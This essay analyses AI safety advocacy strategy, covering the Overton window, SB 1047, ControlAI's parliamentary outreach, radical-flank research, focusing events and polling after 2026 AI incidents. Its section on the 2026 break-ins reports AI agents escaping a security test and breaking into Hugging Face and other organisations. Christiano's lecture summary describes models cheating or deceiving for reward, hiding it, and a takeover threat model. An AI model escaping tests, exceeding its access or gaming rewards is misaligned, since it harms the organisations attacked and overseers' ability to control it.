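In *tlevin's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, Trevor Levin argues that radical proposals can make "you, your allies, and your ideas look unreasonable". He thinks the Overton window metaphor obscures this risk, because nobody closes a real window by accident while trying to open it. Policymakers have little time, he argues, so they judge proposals partly by whether credible people agree on them. A small law is hard to reverse once it passes and makes the remaining request smaller, which Levin calls a ratchet effect. He acknowledged that he knew of little systematic evidence for either side.

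Some readers with experience in Washington disagreed. One replied that Congress now passes few bills and that they tend to be very large. But the reader added that many small proposals pass as parts of large bills, which partly supports Levin. Another had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and none complained about radical ideas. They disliked visitors who didn't understand why a proposal couldn't move quickly. However, policymakers may have been reluctant to complain about radical ideas to someone who might have proposed them.

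Anton Leicht, who thinks advocates asked for a treaty too early, also opposes a popular movement. His September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* credits AI safety with two assets, "latent authentic political support and high expert-level credibility", and he fears a movement would waste both. Politicians take public anger seriously when it looks spontaneous. He thinks this is why the Senate voted to keep state AI laws, and that supporters of the proposed ban on those laws could have dismissed the same anger if wealthy safety donors had organised it.

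Leicht also worries that useful policies keep changing as the technology changes, while members of a movement tend to see a new demand as a betrayal. He cites a threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a demand that would already be out of date. The adjustable threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at that number. Leicht prefers narrow groups such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

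One of his arguments is out of date. He wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as Britain's exit from the European Union to unite a broad movement, but the petition for a ban on superintelligence appeared the following month.

### Two readings of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, mentioned mass casualties and dangerous weapons but not human extinction. Soares had advised its drafters to name the danger of extinction and demand stronger rules. One drafter later told him that the veto proved him wrong, arguing that the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed.

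Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying regulation would "set the U.S. behind China", and JD Vance saying it would "entrench the tech incumbents". He takes these remarks to mean that politicians saw the bill as red tape for a normal industry. He also thinks people find it suspicious when someone who expects everyone to die asks for annual safety reports.

Neither quotation mentions SB 1047, so they are weak evidence of how anyone understood it. Soares also makes the bill sound milder than it was, since it required more than reports. Leaving extinction out of the text didn't hide the motive, because one co-sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Opponents could still mock the bill's supporters as doomsayers, and its text didn't explain why they were worried.

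The drafter has the better case on what can pass. Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. A stronger SB 1047 would have given companies more to attack, and it's hard to think of an opponent who would have supported it for being stronger. But Soares could accept all of this and still argue that a bolder bill might have made legislators discuss extinction even if it failed. It is much harder to establish whether avoiding the word strengthened the taboo, since nobody knows what legislators would have said about a bill that used it.

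The disagreement has narrowed a little. The drafter told Soares that the endorsements for his book were "slightly breaking" their idea of where the Overton window was. They added that although courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

### Most officials have never heard the argument

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, thinks the number of conversations matters more than their tone. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. At least a third of the policymakers its author had met at international forums didn't know that serious people saw a big problem. These are one person's impressions, and the author admits to having an interest, because CeSIA does this kind of outreach.

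In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Of 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance, 518 contained "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". But these word counts understate how often the submissions discussed losing control of AI. A reader found that about 7% raised some concern about it.

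The post also reports that 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles about every 5.5 months. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the increase was recent, because growth from four or five members to 40 by mid-2026 would mean doubling about once a year on average.

Tone still affects how many officials hear the argument, because they don't hear it in a meeting where nobody mentions extinction. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would ignore everything else. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign and pressing the others to name the risks, then sent its own submission.

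CeSIA's head and Alfour agree that officials need to hear about extinction, but disagree about how easily officials will be convinced. In the post, CeSIA's head cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes very little, by about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser will change almost nothing, so officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Alfour thinks most officials care as soon as they understand the risk.

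The post recommends moving people from research into advocacy. It counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and its author would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. Moving people out of research on superintelligence treaties could be a mistake, because only a few dozen people seem to study them, and a government that suddenly wanted a treaty would need their work.

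### ControlAI's meetings and signatures

ControlAI has been briefing British politicians on extinction risk since November 2024, reaching most of them through cold emails, and asks them to sign a short statement. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, 125 had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three of them sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of Britain's 650 MPs had signed. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

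Emails from voters had much less effect. The same article estimates that more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers directly produced only five to ten of the signatures.

All these figures, including those in the article, come from ControlAI. The success rate leaves out politicians who ignored the first email, who were probably less interested to begin with. In February 2026, a sceptical reader of Alfour's post counted 35 MPs among the campaign's 112 supporters and searched for what five of those MPs, picked at random, had said about AI. The reader found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI or had discussed matters such as deepfakes and data centres. Five web searches are a crude test, but they suggest that many signatories don't treat the issue as a priority.

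The statement is also less radical than the campaign behind it. Its signatories say that scientists and company heads have warned of extinction and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" (ControlAI). A politician could sign it and still oppose a ban. Another of Alfour's readers argued that information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but passing a law that costs companies a lot of money requires persuasion.

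ControlAI later won support for a stronger demand. It drafted the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would ban AI systems capable of seriously damaging British security, let the government restrict their "precursors", and commit Britain to leading an international coalition for a ban. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, due on 13 November, because private members' bills rarely become law and this one lacked government backing. Still, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, which meant endorsing a ban.

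It's unclear how much of that support came from ControlAI's meetings. The letter followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and either could have persuaded a politician who had never met a campaigner. Results from before that summer are better evidence of the meetings' effect. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that ControlAI attributes to its campaign, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium. In Canada, one ControlAI employee, Samuel Buteau, assembled a cross-party group of MPs, and parliamentary hearings followed.

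Alfour says experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to warnings about extinction. His results refute that claim, at least for Britain. They don't show that bluntness works better than a modest message, because nobody gave similar politicians the modest version. A campaign could test this by inviting 200 MPs to meetings and randomly assigning half to hear about extinction and half to hear the modest message.

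### Experiments on radical flanks

A movement's radical wing can affect support for its moderate wing, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines studied this in the American civil rights movement and found that outside donors gave more to moderate organisations in the 1960s as militant ones became prominent.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied only the second group's goals and tactics, each separately. When the second group used extreme tactics such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more, because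 it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical goals alone did not have this effect.

MIRI's goal of a halt is radical, but its methods are books, talks and a draft treaty. If the result carries over to AI, demanding a halt would do little to help moderate groups or make safety testing look reasonable. The result might not carry over, because people know much less about the AI safety movement than about climate activism.

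In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which extreme tactics, such as blocking highways and vandalism, reduced support for the movement that used them. In five of the six, the tactics also reduced support for the movement's cause. A moderate group can therefore gain from comparison with radicals while the goal they share loses support.

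The evidence from real protests is weaker. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) analyzed YouGov surveys of 1,415 people in Britain from before and after the disruption. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the study had no control group, and someone who paid more attention to climate news that week might have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth anyway.

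A 1975 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggests that a large request makes people more likely to accept a modest one only when the same person makes both. The researchers asked students to accompany young offenders on a trip to the zoo. When that was the only request, about 32% agreed. When the same person had first asked for about two years of weekly volunteering and been refused, 56% agreed to the zoo trip. When a different person had made the large request, only 11% agreed. Each group had fewer than 20 students, and agreeing to a favour differs from supporting a law. If legislators react in the same way, a moderate think tank would gain nothing from MIRI's demand for a halt, whereas a group that asked for a ban and then accepted compulsory testing might do better.

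### When a demand becomes partisan

Party loyalty can matter more than a proposal's content. In *Party over policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen found that students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party they were told supported it. Liberal students backed a harsh policy when told that Democrats supported it, and most participants denied that the party's position had influenced them.

In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared American news coverage of climate change with opinion polls over several decades. They concluded that Republican voters became sceptical largely in reaction to the Democratic politicians they saw in the news. If AI follows the same pattern, a ban that voters associate with Bernie Sanders could lose Republican support however well its advocates explain it.

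Modest proposals face this problem too. Cruz and Vance objected to regulation in terms that would apply to almost any AI law, and a safety-reporting bill from California Democrats is easy to present as a partisan project. Blunt messages can come from both parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory tests of whether advanced AI might escape human control. Miotti quotes Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", and ControlAI has offered its own draft ban to offices of both parties.

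Most Republicans and most Democrats still wanted more AI regulation in October 2026, so campaigners could lose bipartisan support if one party adopts the cause as its own. CeSIA's head dismisses this fear, arguing that AI is already partisan, but that seems premature.

### When bluntness helps moderates and when it hurts them

A blunt demand is most likely to help in a private meeting with an official who hasn't heard the argument and can ask questions. It is riskier as a public slogan. David Manheim (2026), in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, cites "Defund the Police", which activists adopted in 2020 after a police officer murdered George Floyd. He says they expected an extreme demand to make moderate police reforms look reasonable. Republicans instead attached the slogan to Democrats in general, and moderates spent two years denying that they supported it.

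Manheim's main criticism, that people easily explain changes in opinion afterwards but can't predict them, also applies to his own account. Many of those activists also meant the slogan literally, so its failure isn't a clean test of a tactic. But his warning also applies to careful silence. People who softened their language about AI for years expected to prepare the public gradually, but the public became interested almost overnight because the technology improved. Manheim thinks most of their work to build credibility helped, but that their hedging left them less ready to state their case when people finally asked.

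Violence is the clearest danger to moderates. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about extinction from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, after podcast clips emerged of him saying that people should burn down the AI laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

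Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates if the public clearly distinguishes the two. He doubts that this is possible in AI safety, where radicals and moderates often share donors and few outsiders know the difference. Moderates can make the difference clearer by taking money from different donors and by openly rejecting the radical demand. In November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei rejected a full pause while proposing his own safety law. He could present that law as the middle option because other people were demanding a ban.

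## Which events and evidence would shift attention next?

Many people in the AI industry expect governments to limit AI only after a disaster. Some earlier disasters led governments to pass laws that had stalled for years, but others changed little, partly because nobody had an agreed proposal ready. Attention to AI rose sharply in the months after the AI break-ins of 2026, which killed no one, but the share of American voters who feared for humanity's future hardly changed.

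### Which disasters change policy

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that exposes a wider danger. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups also mobilised, some to widen the issue and others to contain it.

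How much an accident changes policy can depend on how visible the harm is and how divided people already are, as two cases in Birkland's *After Disaster* show. Bills on oil spills had been stuck in Congress for 14 years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. The damage was easy to see on television, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. One old dispute was whether federal law should override stricter state laws, and after the spill Congress let the states keep theirs. Legislators working on AI are having the same dispute. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less change. Its effects were hard to see, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already firmly divided.

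Preparation between disasters also matters. Lecture slides on the book from MIT OpenCourseWare compare what witnesses told Congress about earthquakes and hurricanes. When no particular disaster had prompted the hearing, earthquake witnesses mostly discussed the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards, while hurricane witnesses still mostly discussed disaster relief. Seismologists and engineers had a programme to promote before the next earthquake, but there was no equally organised group for hurricanes.

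Attention fades even after an enormous event, as Downs's cycle predicts. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's main problem. By August 2026 less than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). But the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, has outlasted most of that concern.

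### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

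The public reaction came mostly in September. Most participants in that summer's focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack. Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Muldowney (*AI apocalypse now?*, 2026) thinks such predictions are exaggerated, but accepts that this one reached the general public when earlier ones had not. Lovely (*We have started losing control of AI*, 2026), who had reported on AI risk for years, thought a much wider public was facing it for the first time. Four days after the resignation, Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described people discussing the end of civilisation at the office and over dinner.

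By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. So one man's resignation and a chief executive's essay seem to have reached more people than the break-in did, though the break-in probably made both easier to believe.

Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" also grew by more than 5,000% between August and September. Google Trends labels any search that grows this much a "breakout", so the figure may only mean that the phrase passed that threshold. The phrase could also still be rare if few people had searched for it before. An app company publicised the trend, along with a rise in searches for water purification tablets and stone tools.

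In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a proposed ban on superintelligence after the break-ins but five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it. Other proposals and a voluntary accord with companies followed, but no federal law limiting AI development has been enacted.

### What the same questions show

Polls taken after an event are much more informative if the pollster asked the same question before it. Jain (2026) found in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters polled in late May and early June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. An October poll for ABC found that 33% of adults saw a high risk of it. The two pollsters used different wording and questioned different groups, so the higher figure may not mean that concern rose.

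Surveys that repeat the same questions show more mixed results. *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, from Reuters, compares two Reuters/Ipsos polls, and Saad compares two years of Gallup's survey of workers.

| Statement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk (Reuters, voters) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
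| AI is having a negative impact on society (The Straits Times, adults) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| Technology could make my job obsolete (Saad, workers) | 20%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters, voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |

The first question is the closest to superintelligence, and its result stayed the same through a year of alarming AI news. The polls were 14 months apart, so the figure could have risen and fallen in between. The three-point rise in the second row could be chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is almost four points. The August poll was also taken after the Hugging Face attack, so the second row measures the effect of September's news, not the attack.

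The incidents may have changed how often people thought about AI, or what they were willing to say about it, without changing how dangerous they thought it was. This fits Gallup's salience figures, which had barely changed by September.

### What else changed that year

The incidents of 2026 are a poor natural experiment because no comparable group was unaffected by them and much else happened at the same time. The United States went to war with Iran in February. According to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), 43% of Americans were very concerned about energy prices in January, 60% in July and 74% by early October. This concern may have made people angrier about data centres, which use a lot of electricity, regardless of their views on rogue agents.

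The war also explains the last row of the table better than the break-ins do. In March, Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* described reports that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude to choose targets in Iran. American forces had destroyed an elementary school there, and the military would not say whether AI had helped plan the strike.

Public opinion of AI was already worsening before July. YouGov (2025) found that more Americans feared AI would end the human race than in March of that year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that more people expected AI to do harm in their daily lives. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports Pew's finding that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.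 Anyone who looked only at the months around the break-ins could mistake this long trend for an effect of the break-ins.

Diplomacy had also restarted before the break-ins. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* says AI safety returned to the public US–China agenda in May, and gives much of the credit to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The American order on testing models' cyber abilities followed in June. The break-ins did give people new arguments. In September the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cited them as a reason for the two governments to discuss loss of control, though it expected no treaty.

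### Whose fault was it?

People who agree on the facts of the break-in draw different lessons from it. Lovely concludes that humans have begun to lose control of AI and should shut it down. Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, blames poor human supervision and the enormous computing power that OpenAI gave its agents. MK.ru's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian article, also quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey, who thinks the people responsible need controlling, rather than the AI.

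In an essay reprinted by nuclear-news as *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), the antitrust writer Matt Stoller suggests treating AI like other risky products. Courts could apply the ordinary law of negligence and fraud to the people who build it. He fears that an atmosphere of doom lets companies write special rules for themselves.

Each reading leads to a different remedy, so the event did not by itself favour a ban. Lovely's reading would justify a halt, Rogge's would justify stricter security, and Stoller's would justify lawsuits. Birkland's research suggests the outcome depends a good deal on which group is best organised when the argument takes place.

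### The "AI Chernobyl"

Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect an accident with a large death toll, which they call an "AI Chernobyl", to bring Trump and Xi together. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, to imagine 93 million people without electricity for a month and two million dead.

Some people who know the industry well share the expectation. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, the historian Nils Gilman writes that Stuart Russell told him about an AI chief executive who expects no government action before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considers this the best case, and the worst case is that governments do nothing until something irreversible happens. Gilman doesn't name the executive, so readers can't check the story. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton also thinks such a catastrophe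 is only a matter of time.

They have disasters of different sizes in mind. Russell puts Chernobyl's toll at around 4,000 lives, so the Harrises' example would be 500 times deadlier. A smaller disaster is more likely to happen but less likely to get two presidents to negotiate.

The aftermath of the real Chernobyl only partly supports the prediction. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. That September, governments adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that might affect their neighbours and the other setting up a system for helping one another. They moved quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years. But neither treaty limited reactors. Governments didn't adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relied on countries reviewing one another's reports.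 Ukraine kept running reactors at the Chernobyl site until 2000. If governments followed this precedent after an AI disaster, they would quickly create a duty to report incidents, but limits on capability would take much longer, if they came at all.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, suggested a different precedent in the Guardian: the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, which ended public interest in airships. However, travellers could take aeroplanes instead, and no great power thought it would lose a war without passenger airships. AI companies and governments have much stronger reasons to carry on after a disaster.

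### Why waiting for a disaster is a bad plan

The first disaster could come too late for anyone to learn from it. A system clever enough to take control might avoid causing a smaller accident first, because that would warn people.

A disaster could also mislead people. If AI agents cut off a country's electricity, its leaders might blame a foreign enemy. OpenAI took days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and a president in a blackout might have only hours to respond. Even a government that identified the cause correctly might decide that it needs more powerful AI to defend itself, rather than limits on AI. The public could also divide along party lines, as it did over nuclear power. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. 40% of Democrats see a high risk of extinction,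 compared with 24% of Republicans.

A third danger is that frightened legislators pass bad laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. The law greatly expanded government surveillance, and parts of it remained in force long after fear of terrorism had faded. A similar law on AI could give officials sweeping powers over computing without making superintelligence less likely.

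Governments can also act quickly without a disaster. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because tests had shown alarming hacking abilities. The department lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, according to Gilman, so the test results did not lead to a lasting rule.

Preparation is worthwhile whether or not a disaster comes. The short proposals Leicht recommends could state what would trigger a halt, who would verify it and when it would expire. An expiry date would reduce the risk of another Patriot Act, although Congress renewed that law's temporary powers several times.

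### When insiders speak

Coxon's resignation suggests that a credible person can attract attention without a disaster. Paul Christiano has more authority than Coxon did. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method behind ChatGPT, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

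Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He argues that developers reward models for high scores, so models learn to pursue high scores, and some cheat or deceive people to get them. When developers punish the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, but lacked agents that treated humans as obstacles and aimed to take full control.

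Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He admits that no model or set of past cases supports any particular number. He wants developers to slow down now, until they have the security and institutions to stop later if necessary.

An insider's warning is most persuasive when it conflicts with the insider's interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a statement attributed to a convicted criminal. He persuaded very few when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Similarly, Adam Berinsky found in 2017 that Republicans were especially effective at correcting a false rumour about President Obama's health law, because their party opposed the law.

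Christiano fits this pattern only in part. As a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, he has little to gain by asking OpenAI to slow down. But his estimate was already high in 2023, so he has changed how publicly and urgently he speaks more than what he believes. It would be stronger evidence if a prominent sceptic such as Yann LeCun changed his mind. Insiders can also cast doubt on the extinction warnings. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) cites a BBC report in which staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind called the warnings vague.

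### Agreement among scientists

Climate scientists have tried to influence opinion by telling the public how many of them agree. In what Sander van der Linden and colleagues call the "gateway belief" model, someone who learns that nearly all experts accept a danger becomes more convinced of it, then more worried, and then more willing to support action. A 2024 study tested the idea on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Learning about the consensus corrected their estimates of it and slightly increased their belief and worry, but did not directly increase their support for public action.

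The best result concerns vaccines. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found in 2021 that 90% of Czech doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while most of the public thought far fewer did, often only half. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted at least nine months.

AI researchers have no 90% consensus that superintelligence would cause extinction, and anyone who claimed one would be making it up. The median researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but individual estimates vary widely. Researchers may agree more on a narrower claim, such as that nobody can yet show that a system far more intelligent than its developers would stay under control. Very few officials could judge that claim for themselves, so a survey that established broad agreement on it could be useful to them.

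Two bodies could produce such a finding. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its first full edition, in January 2025, recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals. The panel reports every year but cannot recommend policies or cover military uses, and the United States voted against appointing its members. A report that the United States ignored would not help much with a treaty, even if China accepted it, but it could still give other governments a common account of the danger.

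### Showing that inspection works

Arms control offers a good precedent for a practical demonstration of verification. In July 1986, American scientists working with a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Many in Washington had assumed that the Soviets would never allow this. Two years later the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites. In 1990 the Senate approved a treaty limiting the size of underground tests by 98 votes to 0, sixteen years after Nixon had signed it. Gorbachev's arrival explains much of the change, and neither side gave up much by accepting the limit. But by then senators could no longer object that nobody knew how to check compliance.

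An equivalent for AI could begin with friendly countries. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to check that they produce the same fingerprints. To test a scheme like this, one team could try to hide a forbidden run in a data centre while another looked for it. Success would weaken the objection that cheating is undetectable, though countries would still want to win the race to superintelligence. A published failure would also be useful, because it would show negotiators what they can't yet promise.

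### Asking citizens chosen by lot

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary citizens to have a direct part in making laws. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that elections favour a narrow group of people, and proposes assemblies of citizens chosen by lottery. Members would hear from experts and interested groups, discuss the evidence in small groups and then vote.

The best-known success is in Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens in 2017 recommended much more liberal abortion laws than most politicians thought voters would accept. The next year, 66% of voters supported repealing the constitutional ban. The assembly helped politicians see what the public would tolerate, so it was a direct way to test the Overton window. France's climate assembly is a warning that politicians may not follow through. President Macron promised to pass on the 150 members' proposals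 "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

A citizens' assembly would suit superintelligence because support for a ban depends so much on the alternatives offered. Members could spend several weekends on those alternatives, whereas poll respondents have a few seconds. But the choice of expert witnesses would be contentious, and an assembly in one country can't commit another. The term could also be confused with events such as the Pro-Human Assembly, a September forum that Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes. Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined it, and its organisers invited speakers instead of choosing citizens by lot.

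### What to watch in 2027

Speeches and petitions will be weak evidence in 2027 because so many prominent people have already made or signed them. Each marker below would require someone to give something up, share control or change an established position. The evidence ratings are judgements.

| Audience | Most plausible lever | Evidence for it | Marker in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | A consensus report that separates agreed claims from disputed ones | Moderate for correcting beliefs about what experts think, weak for changing policy | The UN panel or Bengio's report states an agreed finding on whether anyone can control superintelligence |
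| Policy specialists | A working demonstration of verification | Moderate, from nuclear testing | Inspectors publish a trial in which another team tried to hide a training run |
| The public | Repeated incidents with identifiable victims | Moderate for attention, weak for lasting concern | AI has its own row in Gallup's table, at 5% or more for several months |
| Legislators | Insiders trusted by both parties, with a bill ready | Moderate, mostly from other subjects | A Republican co-sponsors a new version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
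| Company leaders | Public pressure from their own senior staff and directors | Weak, mostly from one summer | A leading company endorses a specific federal bill that lets the government block its models |
| The American and Chinese governments | A serious incident, with a short agreement already drafted | Moderate for reporting rules, weak for limits | Both publish the same list of incidents that they must report to each other |
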